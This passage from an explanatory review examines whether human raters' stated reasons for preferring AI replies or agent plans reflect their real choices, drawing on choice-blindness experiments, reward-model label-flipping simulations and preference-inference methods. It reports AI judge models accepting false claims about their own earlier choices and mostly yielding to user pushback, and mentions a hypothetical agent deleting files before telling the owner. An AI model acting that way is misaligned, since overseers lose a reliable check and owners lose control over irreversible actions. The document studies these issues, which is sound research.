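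Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, had people type their reasons, as raters usually do. Each of 32 participants explained ten choices between faces, but in five of them the software had swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Participants reported 16.9% of the swaps straight away. Twelve people reported at least one swap at the time, and another 12 mentioned the swaps afterwards, when a questionnaire asked about problems with the task. In total, 75% of participants reported swaps, although some of the later reports may have been guesses.

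The explanations may also have changed what people liked. When participants rated the faces later that day, the gap between their ratings of chosen and rejected faces was 0.68 standard deviations if they had only chosen, 0.91 if they had explained their real choice, and 0.38 if they had explained a swapped choice. About two weeks later, all three gaps were between 0.54 and 0.58. Writing reasons for Plan A might similarly make a rater like it more for a while. But participants also saw one face again while explaining their choice, which may have caused part of the difference.

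### Noticing a swap without mentioning it

People who say nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a computer version of the task. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and in 8 of 30 trials they were then shown the wrong photograph as their choice. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. Participants identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported, and wrongly marked only about 3% of the other pairs.

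Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened more at swapped photographs than at the ones they had chosen, including in trials where they didn't report a swap. Ten people never mentioned a swap during the task, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for choosing the photograph on the screen.

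If these people knew they hadn't chosen that photograph, they were giving insincere reasons to go along with what the experimenter seemed to want, which isn't confabulation. Raters may do the same when they have to enter a reason in a text box and don't have one.

The results were weaker for faces, which Grassi and colleagues used in a second experiment with 23 people. Afterwards, people identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported. But faces are hard to remember, and people identified only 53% of the swaps they had reported at the time. They also wrongly marked about 9% of the unswapped pairs. These figures suggest that people noticed about 47% of the unreported face swaps, compared with about 96% of the unreported photograph swaps. The estimates assume that people remember swaps they noticed but didn't report as often as ones they reported, and that they mark swaps they missed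 as often as unswapped pairs.

This estimate could be too high, because someone who noticed nothing at the time might work out later, from the sheet, which pairs had been swapped. The pupil measurements are also ambiguous. In the face experiment, pupils widened even for swaps that people neither reported nor identified later. Those people may have noticed the swap and forgotten it, or their brains may have registered a mismatch they weren't aware of. Grassi and colleagues call their evidence of silent detection conclusive, which seems fair for many of the photograph swaps but too strong for the faces.

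Their experiments also gave people five seconds to look at the swapped picture before explaining, and used no sleight of hand. A good magic trick may hide more swaps, or it may make people more reluctant to accuse the person in front of them. Either way, people in the original experiment probably noticed more swaps than the 13% they reported.

### Why an inference can feel like a memory

Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people feel sure of a reason when there are few possible causes and the one they name is easy to notice and plausible. All of this can be true even when the cause they name is not the real one. People also know many private facts, such as what they were paying attention to and what they intended, so they may assume that they can observe the causes of their choices in the same way.

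In *People confabulate with high confidence*, Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021) measured confidence directly. Thirty people looked at a face and a spiral overlaid on a screen and chose which one to focus on. Software tried to work out their choice from electrodes on their scalps. The screen then showed them the image the software had inferred, presented as their choice, but in a quarter of the trials the software deliberately showed the other image. People then reported which image they had focused on and how confident they were.

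People who accepted the false feedback were more confident than those who correctly reported their own choice. People accepted it most often when the brain signals favouring one image were weak and variable. This suggests that people rely more on outside cues when they have little internal evidence, and can still feel very sure.

The software's errors could explain part of this result. On training trials, in which people focused on an image the researchers had specified, it identified the image 78% of the time. If it did equally well in the main task, the "false" feedback was accidentally true in about 26 of each person's 120 deceptive trials. Anyone who confidently agreed with this accidentally true feedback would have been right, but the researchers would have counted them as confabulating. The software was also most likely to make these errors when the signals were weak. Participants also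 reported only what they had chosen, and nobody asked them why.

Other evidence suggests that confidence is sometimes informative. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), people in Argentina stated how far they agreed with 12 political statements. In the online version, the software later showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the scale. When asked if they wanted to correct the answers, people left 55% of the altered ones as they were. But they reported lower confidence in these answers than in their real ones.

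Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection, but some of it may have a simpler explanation. The software always moved an altered answer to just past the midpoint, and people might feel less confident in a lukewarm answer whether or not they sensed it was wrong. Developers could ask raters how sure they are of their reasons, but shouldn't assume the most confident raters are the most accurate.

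### What people can report accurately

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue that the accuracy of a report depends on what the person was asked and when. People can usually report what they were paying attention to, especially if they do so while thinking or immediately afterwards. People who are asked about something they never paid attention to have to infer an answer.

In one study that Ericsson and Simon discuss, a boy learned to predict from patterns whether he would win on a wheel of fortune. When the experimenters asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he accurately said he didn't know. They kept pressing him, which led him to give a description that didn't fit the real patterns.

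Better questions can also bring out influences that earlier researchers thought were unconscious. In several experiments, people learned pairs of words more easily if they had previously learned other words that linked them. When researchers questioned them informally afterwards, nobody seemed aware of using the linking words. Dean and Martin (1966) instead showed people each word again and asked exactly what came to mind. More than half reported using at least one linking word. Nisbett and Wilson's students might have said more about "ocean–moon" if someone had questioned them this way.

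Ericsson and Simon's account is a reason to ask raters to think aloud as they read the server plans, instead of asking them afterwards why they chose. A rater might say, "It deletes them without checking, so what if there's a contract in there?" The developers would then know that the rater had thought about losing a contract before choosing. Ericsson and Simon also find that thinking aloud changes how people think only if the instructions make them report things they would otherwise have ignored. The request for reasons in the jam experiment probably made people do that.

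However, thinking about something doesn't guarantee that it influenced the choice. The rater may have worried about the contract and still chosen A because it was on the left. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they attended to and intended, but deny that people can observe how those things affected the decision. Ericsson and Simon's account of attention and memory doesn't show that people can observe this.

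*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical defence of introspection, argues that sceptics misread the stockings experiment by confusing the causes of a decision process with the process itself. On this view, someone who can't say why the rightmost pair appealed to them may still know how they decided. Even if this is right, this defence too is of limited use to developers who read raters' reasons, because they usually want to know the causes.

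### Judgements about harm

Raters may reject Plan B because it could do harm, and people sometimes struggle to explain such judgements. In an experiment Bortolotti describes, Haidt (2001) told people about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and feel closer afterwards. Most people said it was wrong but had trouble saying why. Some said the couple might have a baby or damage their relationship, although the story ruled out both. Haidt calls this *moral dumbfounding*. He thinks an immediate emotional reaction, such as disgust, produces the judgement, and people then look for arguments to support it.

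Bortolotti mentions other explanations. Some people may believe incest is wrong whatever its consequences, and this may be their real reason even if they can't defend it further. Others may not accept the story. Someone who doubts that contraception is completely reliable can sincerely object that the sister might become pregnant, and that worry may have influenced their judgement.

The developers could try something similar with Plan B. Suppose a rater writes, "B might delete a contract", and the developers reply that the firm keeps a complete copy of every file in another building. If the rater still rejects B, the risk of losing a contract probably wasn't the whole reason. The rater may feel that an agent shouldn't delete people's files without asking, even if nothing is lost. The rater may also not trust the copy, so the developers would have to ask about that before drawing a conclusion.

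### What raters could correctly report about Plan A

Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report an influence correctly when it comes to mind easily, seems a plausible cause, and has few plausible rivals. They also expect accurate reports from people who have learned explicit rules for a decision, such as university admissions officers. This suggests which influences raters of the server plans would mention:

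| What influenced the rater | Would it come to mind as a reason? | Would the rater report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A asks the owner before deleting | Yes, because it is a written step and an obvious advantage | Probably |
| The guidelines put avoiding permanent loss first | Yes, if the rater remembers them | Probably, perhaps as "A is safer" |
| Plan B has no step for checking the files | Less easily, because people tend to overlook what is missing | Sometimes |
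| Plan A's length made it look careful | Perhaps, but length sounds like a poor reason | Probably as "A is more thorough" |
| The previous pair included a reckless plan, which made A look better | No, because the question is about A and B | Rarely |
| Plan A was on the left | No, because position seems irrelevant | Almost never |

The table covers influences that were real. But because safety is a plausible reason, raters also mention it when it played no part in their choice. Suppose 100 raters choose Plan A, 60 of them because it is safer. Of these 60, 57 write "A is safer". The other 40 chose A for its position or length, but 28 of them also write "A is safer" because it is the obvious thing to say. So 85 raters gave this reason, and 57 of them (67%) did choose A for its safety. The developers could have expected 60% before reading any of the reasons, so they have learned very little.

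Outsiders can learn more from a reason they wouldn't have guessed. For example, a rater might write that a clean-up like Plan B once wiped the payroll records at their old job, and that they have distrusted automatic deletion ever since. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people sometimes explain their own reactions better than outsiders can, because they know their own history. This rater may still be inferring why they chose Plan A, but they are using evidence that nobody else has.

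## Experiments that swapped raters' choices

Earlier choice-blindness experiments used faces, photographs and political statements. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran one with people who compared two AI replies and wrote down why one was better, as raters do.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each person read 20 short conversations and picked the better of two replies to each. After ten of these choices, a new page showed only one reply, without an "A" or "B" label, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written justification. Six of these pages showed the reply the person had picked, and the other four showed the one they had rejected. The software blocked pasted text and checked that each answer was long enough, varied enough and in English.

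Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported, and 39 of the 50 people reported none. Wu's 95% interval of 86.2% to 94.2% matches the standard formula for 200 independent trials. But all 18 reports came from 11 people, so the trials weren't independent and the interval should be somewhat wider. The rate is still clearly high, and close to the 87% in the original experiment with faces.

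### What people wrote about the swapped replies

Wu sorted all 200 justifications by which reply they described:

| Category | What the person wrote | Justifications |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | That the reply on the page wasn't the one they had picked | 18 (9%) |
| Recall | Something that fits the reply they had really picked | 69 (34.5%) |
| Accepted | Something that fits the rejected reply on the page | 42 (21%) |
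| Generic | Praise that could fit either reply | 71 (35.5%) |

In one of the "accepted" cases, a user asked why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant picked a reply about the planet Venus, which shines like a bright star in the morning sky. The page then showed the other reply, which described Lucifer as a planet brighter than everything in the night sky except the moon and the sun. The participant praised this reply as specific and accurate, and cited its claim about brightness, which was not in the reply they had picked.

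Only the 42 "accepted" justifications, 21% of the swaps, clearly give reasons for a reply that the person had rejected, compared with 91% in the headline result. In a "recall" case, someone wrote that the reply went into more detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which was true of the reply they had picked but not of the one on the page. That detail may well be why they picked it. They may have remembered their choice and typed a reason without reading the page closely, in which case they missed the swap but still gave a faithful reason.

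Wu treats the "recall" cases as signs of implicit memory. We can't tell how many of them reflect memory without the same coding for the 300 ordinary pages, and Wu reports it only for the swapped ones. Two replies to one question often share content, so a justification can fit the wrong reply by chance. If that happened on 10% of ordinary pages, about 20 of the 69 "recall" cases could also be due to chance. Generic answers such as "Good response. I like it" need the same comparison, because some raters may explain every choice that way, whether or not it was swapped.

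Language models did most of the coding. For detection, two models agreed on every case, which isn't surprising because they only had to find an explicit statement that the reply was the wrong one. Deciding which reply a justification describes is harder. Four models assigned the initial labels, and a manual check changed three. Three further raters then audited the "accepted" category and moved 13 cases out of it. If the 42 is what remained, the audit removed almost a quarter of the original 55. The other categories had no such audit, so some "accepted" cases may still be mislabelled as "recall" or "generic". Wu suggests having people code a sample to check the results.

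### What counted as noticing

Participants weren't asked whether the reply they were shown was the one they had chosen, so they had to volunteer that something was wrong. A complaint about quality didn't count as detection. Someone who wrote "This is vague and gets the facts wrong" about a swapped reply would have counted as missing the swap, although that is an odd thing to write about a reply you have just preferred.

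Some participants noticed the swaps but did not write about them at the time. Nine of the 39 who reported no swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Adding the 11 who had reported at least one, 20 of the 50 participants showed some awareness. The gap between immediate and later reports was even larger in an earlier study, *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. About 10% of adolescents reported a swap when it happened, but over half did when researchers asked them later. Grassi and colleagues also found that people often noticed swapped photographs without saying so.

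People are also more likely to report a swap when the experimenters seem unreliable, as Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* by giving participants cues that the experimenters were competent or incompetent. Prolific workers have little reason to suspect the software, and someone who sees the wrong reply may assume that they clicked the wrong button. They also need a good approval rate to qualify for studies like Wu's, which gives them a reason not to dispute what the page shows. Wu claims that a wish to meet the experimenter's expectations can't explain the result, but the design doesn't rule out that explanation.

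Many of the choices were probably close, too. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Wu accepted any pair where turning one reply into the other meant editing more than a tenth of the text, so some pairs could have been nearly identical. Other participants may have had no settled preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that many ratings are given without one. Plans A and B would be easier to tell apart, since only A includes asking before deleting.

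### A mistaken choice or a changed one

The 42 cases under "accepted" can be read in two ways, which Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett call *choice error* and *choice change* in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* (2019). In a choice error, the person is wrong about which option they chose. In a choice change, they have come to prefer the option in front of them and don't realise that they used to prefer the other one. In a summary of the paper on the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2020), they argue that many cases of choice blindness are choice changes.

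The Lucifer participant may have thought they had picked the reply on the page, or they may have reread it on its own, found it convincing and changed their mind. In the second case, "specific and accurate" was an honest reason for their new preference, but it still couldn't explain the choice the software had recorded a moment earlier.

Showing raters both replies again and asking for a fresh choice would help to distinguish those who had changed their minds from those who had only lost track of their choice. The first group should stay with the swapped reply, while the second might well go back to the original. Wu doesn't report such a test, but cites earlier experiments in which swapped faces and reversed political answers carried over into people's later choices and voting intentions.

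On both readings, the swap came after the choice, so Wu's results, like those with faces, don't show that the justifications on the 300 ordinary pages were false. Wu found that justifications for unreported swaps were about as long as the ordinary ones and took about as long to write. Developers therefore can't pick out invented reasons by looking for short or hurried answers. The similarity doesn't show that the ordinary reasons were also invented, because people may write true and invented reasons at the same speed.

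### Why 91% is not an error rate for labels

In ordinary collection, a rater clicks on Plan A, and the software stores "A over B" before asking for the reason, so a false reason can't change the stored choice. Wu argues that it doesn't matter to developers whether silent participants noticed the swap, since either way they produce "the same corrupted training signal". That would be true if the developers let the second page overwrite the first, or trained on the written reasons. If they train only on the original clicks, the swap doesn't affect the training signal.

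Labels sometimes go wrong for other reasons. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples, and the bug was found only through manual inspection, months after the release. If a similar bug reversed human raters' choices, developers couldn't rely on the raters to notice when they saw their "choice" again, since Wu's participants would have caught 9% of such errors.

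Reading the raters' reasons might catch more swaps. If an AI judge like the one for *PrivacyAlign* could match explanations to responses as well as Wu's coders did, it would have flagged 87 of the 200 swaps, including the 69 "recall" cases and the 18 explicit reports. It would also raise false alarms on ordinary pages, and nobody has measured how many.

### Flipping labels on purpose

In a separate simulation, Wu tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu used 160,800 pairs of chat replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and reversed the labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained two sizes of reward model on the result, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 other pairs whose labels had not been changed.

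Wu measured two things. *Pairwise accuracy* is how often the model gives the higher score to the reply that raters preferred. The *reward margin* is how much higher that score is, on average. By Wu's estimate, the margin falls to half its original size when about 16% of labels are wrong for the small model, and about 33% for the larger one. The small model's accuracy hardly moves until the damage is severe:

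| Labels reversed | Fall in the small model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points, down to chance |

The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this. Suppose 90% of raters prefer Plan A to Plan B. The score gap that fits is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.20. If the software then reverses a random 16% of the labels, the share that favours A becomes:

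0.84 × 90% + 0.16 × 10% = 77.2%

The gap that fits this share is about 1.22, only a little more than half the original, but A still has the higher score. With enough data, random reversals shrink the gap without changing the order as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed. At 50%, the labels contain no information about which plan is better.

Developers who only want the winner among A, B and C can tolerate a smaller gap. A smaller gap matters more when a reward model has to choose between many similar candidates, because the model's errors can easily outweigh it. Wu tested this by having a language model write 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, selecting the reply each reward model scored highest, and scoring those selections with a model trained on the original labels. The selections beat a random pick by 0.335 points when no labels were reversed, and by about zero when 50% were.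 The test favours the reward model trained with no labels reversed, though, because the scoring model was trained on the same labels.

Wu also found that every reward model's highest score rose with the number of candidates, even when 50% of the model's training labels were reversed. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation. It would happen with any scoring method, since the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first two. Developers who watch only the reward model's own scores would miss that the model was bad, whether the cause was reversed labels or something else.

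Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins did far more damage than reversing those on the 30% with the largest. Wu connects this to choice blindness, arguing that people are most easily misled about close calls. But the paper's evidence for that link comes from language models. The test also reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas raters who were guessing about close pairs would get about half of them "right".

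None of these percentages can be combined with the 91%. To find out how close a real dataset is to the point where the margin halves, developers need to know how many of its labels are wrong or unstable. They can estimate this by showing raters the same pair twice. The 56.1% agreement with existing labels may be a warning sign, as Wu suggests, but two people with steady and opposite tastes would also disagree.

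### Swapping the choices of AI judges

Language models that replace human raters have problems of their own. Wu asked fifteen models to judge 200 pairs of replies, then calmly told them that they had preferred the other reply. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. The models' first answers were still in the conversation, so most of them only had to look back. When those answers gave the choice without any reasoning, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1 went from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still almost never accepted it. Open disagreement was much more effective. When Wu correctly named the model's choice but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider, the median model gave way 91.4% of the time. (This figure excludes two of the fifteen models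 because a coding error spoiled their tests.) A model that gives way hasn't forgotten its choice, and reconsidering a close pair can be reasonable, but a judge that almost always gives way is of little use as a check on the person asking. The fifteen models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and current models may behave differently.

### From short replies to plans

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of Wu's human experiment, or a version in which raters compare action plans or trajectories. The most similar earlier study, *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013), had 98 people build imaginary pension portfolios of three to six funds and decide what percentage to put in each. Twice in five rounds, an experimenter replaced one fund before showing people their portfolio and asking them to explain each part of it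 aloud.

People noticed between 28.5% and 37.2% of the swaps. The exact figure depends on whether those who spotted the first swap, and so left the experiment, would also have spotted the second. People were about 4 percentage points more likely to notice a swap for each extra minute they had spent on the portfolio, and about 6 points less likely for each extra fund in it. If plans work the same way, a changed step would be harder to spot in a longer plan, although we can't use a study of three to six funds to estimate how much harder it would be with forty steps.

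McLaughlin and Somerville also examined what people said about 115 swaps that they hadn't noticed. In 62% of cases, people described the fund they had originally chosen. Wu's "recall" cases, which Wu's paper presents as the first evidence of implicit detection in text-based choice blindness, therefore have a clear precedent. Only 20% gave reasons that fitted the replacement and conflicted with the original, like the person who had chosen low-risk American and European bonds and then praised the boom in Asia. That figure may be too low, because McLaughlin and Somerville told their coders to be cautious about calling anything a confabulation. The three human coders agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 for the full set of categories and 0.58 for a simpler one, which suggests that this kind of sorting is hard even for people.

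A more recent experiment changed the action that an AI assistant prepared. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, had 360 people manage an imaginary investment with an assistant that gave scripted replies. Everyone first worked with the assistant on a letter supporting the investment, then decided to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter. The assistant gave 60 of them a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference. They could read it, ask for changes or hold it back, and 45 of the 60 sent it.

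Of those 45 people, 11 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. The other 34 said that they wanted to suspend, but some of them might have changed their minds anyway, since 26 of the 60 people whose assistant wrote the letter they had asked for also ended up preferring suspension. Yang asked about their intentions only after they had sent the letter, so we can't tell from the answers who had noticed the change. No one had to explain the letter either, so the experiment has no stated reasons to examine. It does suggest that a person's approval of a finished document is weak evidence that they checked it against their instructions. The owner of the firm might approve Plan A and then approve a version in which the AI deletes the files first and tells her later.

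An experiment on action plans could combine these designs. Raters would choose between two plans, and on some trials the next page would show their chosen plan with one step missing, such as Plan A without its question to the owner. The page would have a button for reporting mistakes, so that raters wouldn't need to mention them in their written reasons. Human coders would then read the reasons without knowing which pages had been altered. If a rater wrote "I chose it because it asks first" about a plan missing that question, the developers would know that the reason came from memory or guesswork, not from the page. But to find out whether the question had decided the original choice, they would have to change that step before the rater chose.

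## Testing stated reasons against patterns of choice

Developers can test raters' stated reasons by comparing them with estimates of which plan features influence the raters' choices. One way to make these estimates is to change a step in a plan before raters see it. If the choices stay the same, that step probably didn't decide them, even if raters cite it as a reason. Developers can also look for influences in choices they have already collected.

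Researchers who study decisions often use *policy capturing* for this. *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making* describes a form in which people judge a series of invented scenarios whose attributes vary, and researchers use *regression* to find the attribute weights that best predict the judgements. Each weight estimates how much one attribute matters when the other measured attributes are held constant. For the server plans, the attributes might be whether the agent makes a backup, whether it asks the owner, and how long the plan is. If raters keep picking plans with a backup even when those plans are longer, the backup gets a large weight.

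This works only for features that the developers thought to measure. Raters may respond to something that isn't on the list.

### Finding features that nobody listed

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let software propose the features. Their method has four steps:

1. Software turns each reply into an *embedding*, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Subtracting one reply's list from the other's gives a numerical description of how the two differ.
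2. A small neural network called a *sparse autoencoder* learns to compress these differences into 32 features and rebuild them from the features alone. It can use only about four features per pair on average, so it has to find differences that recur across many pairs.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies this description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if the smaller model's answers correlate significantly with the feature's values.
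4. A regression estimates how each feature relates to the raters' choices, with length held constant.

The last step uses this formula:

P(first reply wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)))

The feature's value is positive if the first reply has more of the feature and negative if the second does. β is the feature's weight, γ is the weight of length, and α is a constant. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum replacing the difference between two scores.

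The first three steps show how the options differ, without using the raters' choices. Those choices can only reveal preferences about these differences. If every plan the agent wrote included a backup, for example, no analysis of the choices could show how much raters value backups.

The descriptions are rough. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in each dataset passed the check in step 3, and the average correlation was only 0.33. The method also can't detect a preference for the left-hand option, because the embeddings contain only the text and the researchers shuffled the order.

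Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets of chat replies and forum comments, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows how some features changed a reply's predicted chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
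| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit comments | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| Tulu 3 | Gives a short, minimal reply | −34 |

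Some preferences conflicted between datasets. For example, flippant jokes helped a reply on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers therefore can't assume that weights from one group of raters and tasks apply to another, especially when the new task is judging plans.

On average across the datasets, the features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure was 93% for LMArena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so a short list of features can miss most of what is predictable about raters' choices.

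### Comparing the features with raters' explanations

The Community Alignment dataset includes raters' written reasons, which the method never used. For 5,000 of its comparisons, Movva and colleagues had a language model check whether the rater's explanation mentioned any of the pair's four strongest features. The explanation mentioned at least one in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random features that weren't active in that pair.

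The researchers used this test to check their features, and it is weaker evidence about the raters. A feature counts as strong when the two replies differ a lot on it, whether or not it affects choices. So a rater who chose by position and then described an obvious difference would count as a match. The model also matched reasons to features regardless of direction, so "I liked the list" and "I disliked the list" both matched a feature about lists. A failed match does not show that a reason was unfaithful either, because many explanations were brief or vague.

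A stricter test would compare each rater's reasons with that rater's pattern of choices. Community Alignment makes this possible because it records who made each choice. Movva and colleagues estimated separate weights for individual raters and found that they differed most over whether they preferred prose or lists. Raters as a group clearly preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred prose. If a rater keeps praising lists while mostly choosing prose, developers have grounds to doubt those reasons.

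Surveys can also miss an influence that their questions don't cover. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares people's stated priorities with their ratings of AI replies. Length had the strongest association with ratings, but the survey hadn't covered it. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, compared with 1.93 for lists and headings. The analysis controlled for the prompt, the model that wrote the reply and the reply's position. Longer replies may simply contain more useful information, though, in which case people who value information could have described their priorities correctly.

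### Turning choices into written principles

Another method produces rules instead of numerical features. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model read pairs of replies and the raters' choices, then propose principles that would explain the choices, such as "select the more polite output". Software grouped similar principles and kept one from each group. The model then applied each remaining principle to the pairs, and the researchers kept those that best reproduced the choices.

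To test the final list of principles, they had a model use it to choose between replies. In one experiment they reversed all the human labels, so that the model's default preferences would usually give the wrong answer. Following the principles raised the model's agreement with the reversed labels from 34% to 61% on pairs that hadn't been used to write the principles.

The principles are easy to read, but readers may mistake them for the raters' own reasons. Findeis and colleagues warn that they can't tell whether raters used any of the principles, and that different lists of principles may fit the same choices equally well. Some of their lists included a preference for verbose or redundant replies, which few raters would have followed consciously.

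Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, using each method's ten strongest features or principles per dataset. They put each set of ten into a single regression and found that 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. They also found that the principles tended to be broader, so the methods may work well together.

### Why prediction is not causation

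Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that their features caused people's choices. For example, a general dislike of environmental concerns is unlikely to explain the 34-point drop for sustainability in Community Alignment, because about 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The pairs of replies suggest a better explanation. When someone asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, one reply suggested timeless pieces, while the other urged them to rent or buy second-hand. Raters probably rejected the second reply because it didn't answer the question. A rater who wrote "The other one gives me actual outfits" would have given a faithful reason, even though it doesn't mention sustainability.

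A reward model can learn any feature that predicts raters' choices, so for some purposes it doesn't matter why raters made them. Movva and colleagues took 1,000 LMArena pairs in which one reply refused an unsafe request, and reversed the labels so that the refusal won. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, when guessing would score 25%. They could make this correction without knowing why users had voted against the refusals, but developers who want to check raters' stated reasons need to know what caused the choices.

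Features that occur together in a dataset, like size and colour in the example of the large red box, are hard to separate. *RATE* (2024), a method for studying reward models, addresses this problem for features such as helpfulness and length. Adding length to the regression helps, but developers can't add a feature they haven't measured. Comparing two versions of the same option that differ in only one feature is better.

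*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) made such pairs by having a language model rewrite replies to strengthen one feature, such as jargon, while keeping the length roughly equal. It then collected human preferences on 100 pairs per feature to see where reward models and people disagreed.

Regression sometimes gives nearly the same answer as these tests. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) studied language models' choices between numbers and between names. A regression on the original choices predicted the results of single-feature tests, with correlations of 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names. But numbers have few properties, and changing one while holding the rest steady is fairly easy. A forty-step plan has far more properties, and changing one step may affect what the others do.

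### A single-feature test of the server plans

Suppose 1,000 raters compare Plan A with the original Plan B, and 25% choose B. Safety appears in 70% of the written reasons. The developers then show A to two more groups of 1,000, beside a changed version of B:

| Version of Plan B | Share choosing B | A's lead in Bradley-Terry terms |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 1.10 |
| Asks the owner to confirm before deleting | 30% | 0.85 |
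| Same two steps, described in far fewer words | 45% | 0.20 |

The confirmation step adds 5 points, and shortening the text adds 20. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so both effects are probably real. Planorama's users also preferred plans with shorter steps.

It would be easy to conclude that the raters cared about length and only claimed to care about safety. But there are at least four explanations:

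| Explanation | What might have happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful reasons | Raters found B tiresome to read and then wrote "A is safer" | Give B every safeguard that A has, and see whether people who still choose A call it safer |
| Mixed groups | Some raters care so much about safety that one extra step can't win them over, while others go by length | Have each rater judge many pairs, and estimate their weights separately |
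| A small difference in safety | B still makes no backup, and a busy owner might approve the deletion without looking | Add a backup to B as well |
| Poor coding | Coders counted vague remarks such as "A seems more careful" as safety | Have other people code the reasons again |

The mixed-groups explanation can't account for everything if all 700 safety reasons came from the 750 people who chose A. Only 50 of those people would then have left safety out. Shortening B wins over at least 200 raters per 1,000, so at least 150 of the raters it wins over would have cited safety.

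Those 150 may still have given faithful but incomplete reasons. Someone can prefer A mainly for its safety, but by such a small margin that making B more readable would change their mind.

The confirmation step also makes B longer, which may hide part of the step's effect. To check this, the developers could instead add an equally long step unrelated to safety, such as writing a log entry. If that lowers B's share to 20%, the fairer comparison is between 20% and 30%, and asking the owner adds about 10 points instead of 5.

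Even after this correction, the developers can't compare the 70% directly with the effect on choices, because the 70% is the share of raters who mentioned safety and the 10 points are the share who would switch plans because of one particular safeguard. A safeguard could matter to every rater but change very few choices if most of them already strongly preferred one plan.

### Research on self-insight

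A fairer test is to ask people how much each feature mattered to them and compare their answers with weights estimated from their choices. Psychologists call this *self-insight* research, and the answers often match the weights better than Nisbett and Wilson's experiments would suggest.

*Parental rights or parental wrongs* reports such a test with 191 people choosing between schools. For each of seven attributes, the researchers checked whether people who said it mattered more also gave it more weight in their choices. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 and averaged 0.52, which is typical of earlier research. For simulated participants with assigned weights, the correlations were significantly higher on six of the seven attributes, so errors in estimating the weights probably don't explain all of the gap between what people said and how they chose.

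A low correlation doesn't always mean poor self-insight. Rakow (2014) points out in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that these tests compare two reconstructions of how someone chooses, one from statistics and one from the person's own description. Suppose a rater always picks the plan with a backup and ignores everything else. If the statistical model assumes that everyone weighs all the features, or the questionnaire forces people to spread points across them, the two reconstructions may differ even though the rater knows exactly how they chose.

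Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, designed their studies to avoid this problem. They recruited 300 people for each of three studies. Participants made 100 choices between two rental homes or two real films, with nine attributes of each option listed in a table. The homes' attributes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether they had used certain shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute.

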